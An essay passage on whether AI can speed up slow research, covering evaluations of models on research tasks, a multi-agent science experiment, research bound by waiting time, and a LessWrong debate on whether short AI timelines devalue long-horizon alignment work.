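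In the next round, which Hong described in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A researcher with these habits would be a poor choice for a ten-year problem, even if she worked fast.

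These weaknesses may not last. The leading models met 65% of Epoch's requirements in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, the share of unmet requirements fell by about half in a few weeks.

A more direct test of invention gave a weaker result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how AI would do on others. But the technique is a far smaller advance than a new paradigm. If AI can't yet match it, the AI companies can't count on their models to find a replacement for LLMs during a stall.

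Large numbers of agents don't seem to make up for this. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents do research for twelve weeks. The agents shared a server for their papers, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. They were good at catching errors when they could run the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly fixed errors in their own findings before publishing them. But the agents had few new ideas, and *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

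The human operators chose the research topics and set the budgets. A laboratory that avoids slow or unfashionable questions could therefore keep avoiding them even if it ran hundreds of agents.

### Work that can't go faster

Some research has to wait for something to happen. If a project takes T years, of which w are spent waiting, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the new length is

w + (T − w) / k

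A cancer prevention trial might last 18 years, including 15 spent waiting to see who falls ill. If AI did everything else ten times as fast, the trial would still take 15.3 years, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below 15 without shortening the wait. AI might help researchers shorten it by finding a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that predicts the illness, but testing that sign would itself take years. AI also can't measure the carbon dioxide over Mauna Loa for a past year when nobody took a sample.

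Better AI may make such records more valuable, because it can get more out of them. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, argues that most research on ageing consists of collecting data on very slow processes, and that AI will do better the more of this data it has. The commenter is replying to people who consider human research on ageing pointless because they expect AI to solve the problem. If a study starts following a group of 50-year-olds in 2026, it will have twenty years of data on them by 2046, which is more than a funder who waits for better AI will have by then, however capable the AI is.

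People's attention is another limit. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and it can't enter the library as it stands. Mathlib's volunteers don't accept reviews by AI, and The Next Web reports that about 3,000 proposed additions are already waiting. Buzzard's grant also commits him to adding basic number theory to Mathlib and to writing a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a guide.

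Funders still see a need for this kind of work. In October 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) announced a grant, five times the size of Buzzard's, for a laboratory that will study how AI could change mathematical research and the training of doctoral students.

### Whether to wait for better AI

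The prospect of faster AI gives funders a new reason to put off slow projects. Suppose that a project would take people ten years, and that in three years' time AI may be able to do it in one. A funder who waits will finish in year 4 if the AI arrives. If it doesn't, the funder has to start by hand and will finish in year 13. With a probability p that the AI arrives, waiting gives an earlier finish on average when

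4p + 13(1 − p) < 10

which is true if p is above one in three.

The funder could also start now and switch to AI if it arrives. The project would then finish in year 4 or year 10, in either case no later than if the funder had waited. But the funder might pay three years of salaries for work that the AI then does in weeks. Funders who want to save money will be tempted to wait, and if they all wait, few people will know the subject well when the AI arrives.

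*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) gives a reason to start long research anyway. Many people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, expect powerful AI within a few years, so they avoid theoretical projects that would need decades. Nesov answers that a future AI could continue those projects from the unfinished work and complete them. The better people already understood the problem, the more precisely they could direct the AI. If nobody had begun, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

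The argument applies best to subjects that are far from practical use. Nesov mentions decision theory and agent foundations, which study in general terms how a reasoning system should choose and act. The argument would also weaken the loop that Tsvi describes, because researchers could propose a thirty-year project even to a funder who expects AGI within five years.

In the comments, Nikola Jurkovic replied that someone first has to assign the AI to the project. The leaders of an AI company decide what its agents work on, unless they let the agents choose, so a research direction those leaders don't respect will probably make no progress. He concluded that researchers should now spend much of their effort making their ideas credible and building wide agreement about why those ideas would help. If he is right, a slow and unpopular idea would face much the same obstacle as it does with a grant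 committee, although the researcher would be asking for some weeks of computing instead of ten years' salary.

The commenter johnswentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong people in mind, because outsiders can use AI models for whatever they like as long as one leading company sells access to its models. The Fermat project supports this view to some extent, since Anthropic used an internal model roughly comparable to one it was selling. In a smaller experiment, agents running on three personal subscriptions translated another well-known theorem into Lean in three days.

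Lucas Teixeira objected that AI companies own most of the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could do research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their best models. Outsiders could still use older models, but a lag of a few months would matter a great deal if progress were fast enough.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished theory is better than none, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. He argued that it takes time from safety work on existing systems, and that a mistaken theory could mislead the future AI. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it implies they should carry on as before.

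Handing alignment research over to an AI also requires that people can already trust it, at least partly, to do the work honestly. Lean could check the proofs in a theory of how agents should behave, but not whether the theory described real AI systems. People would have to judge that, and they would be better prepared if some of them had spent years on the subject.
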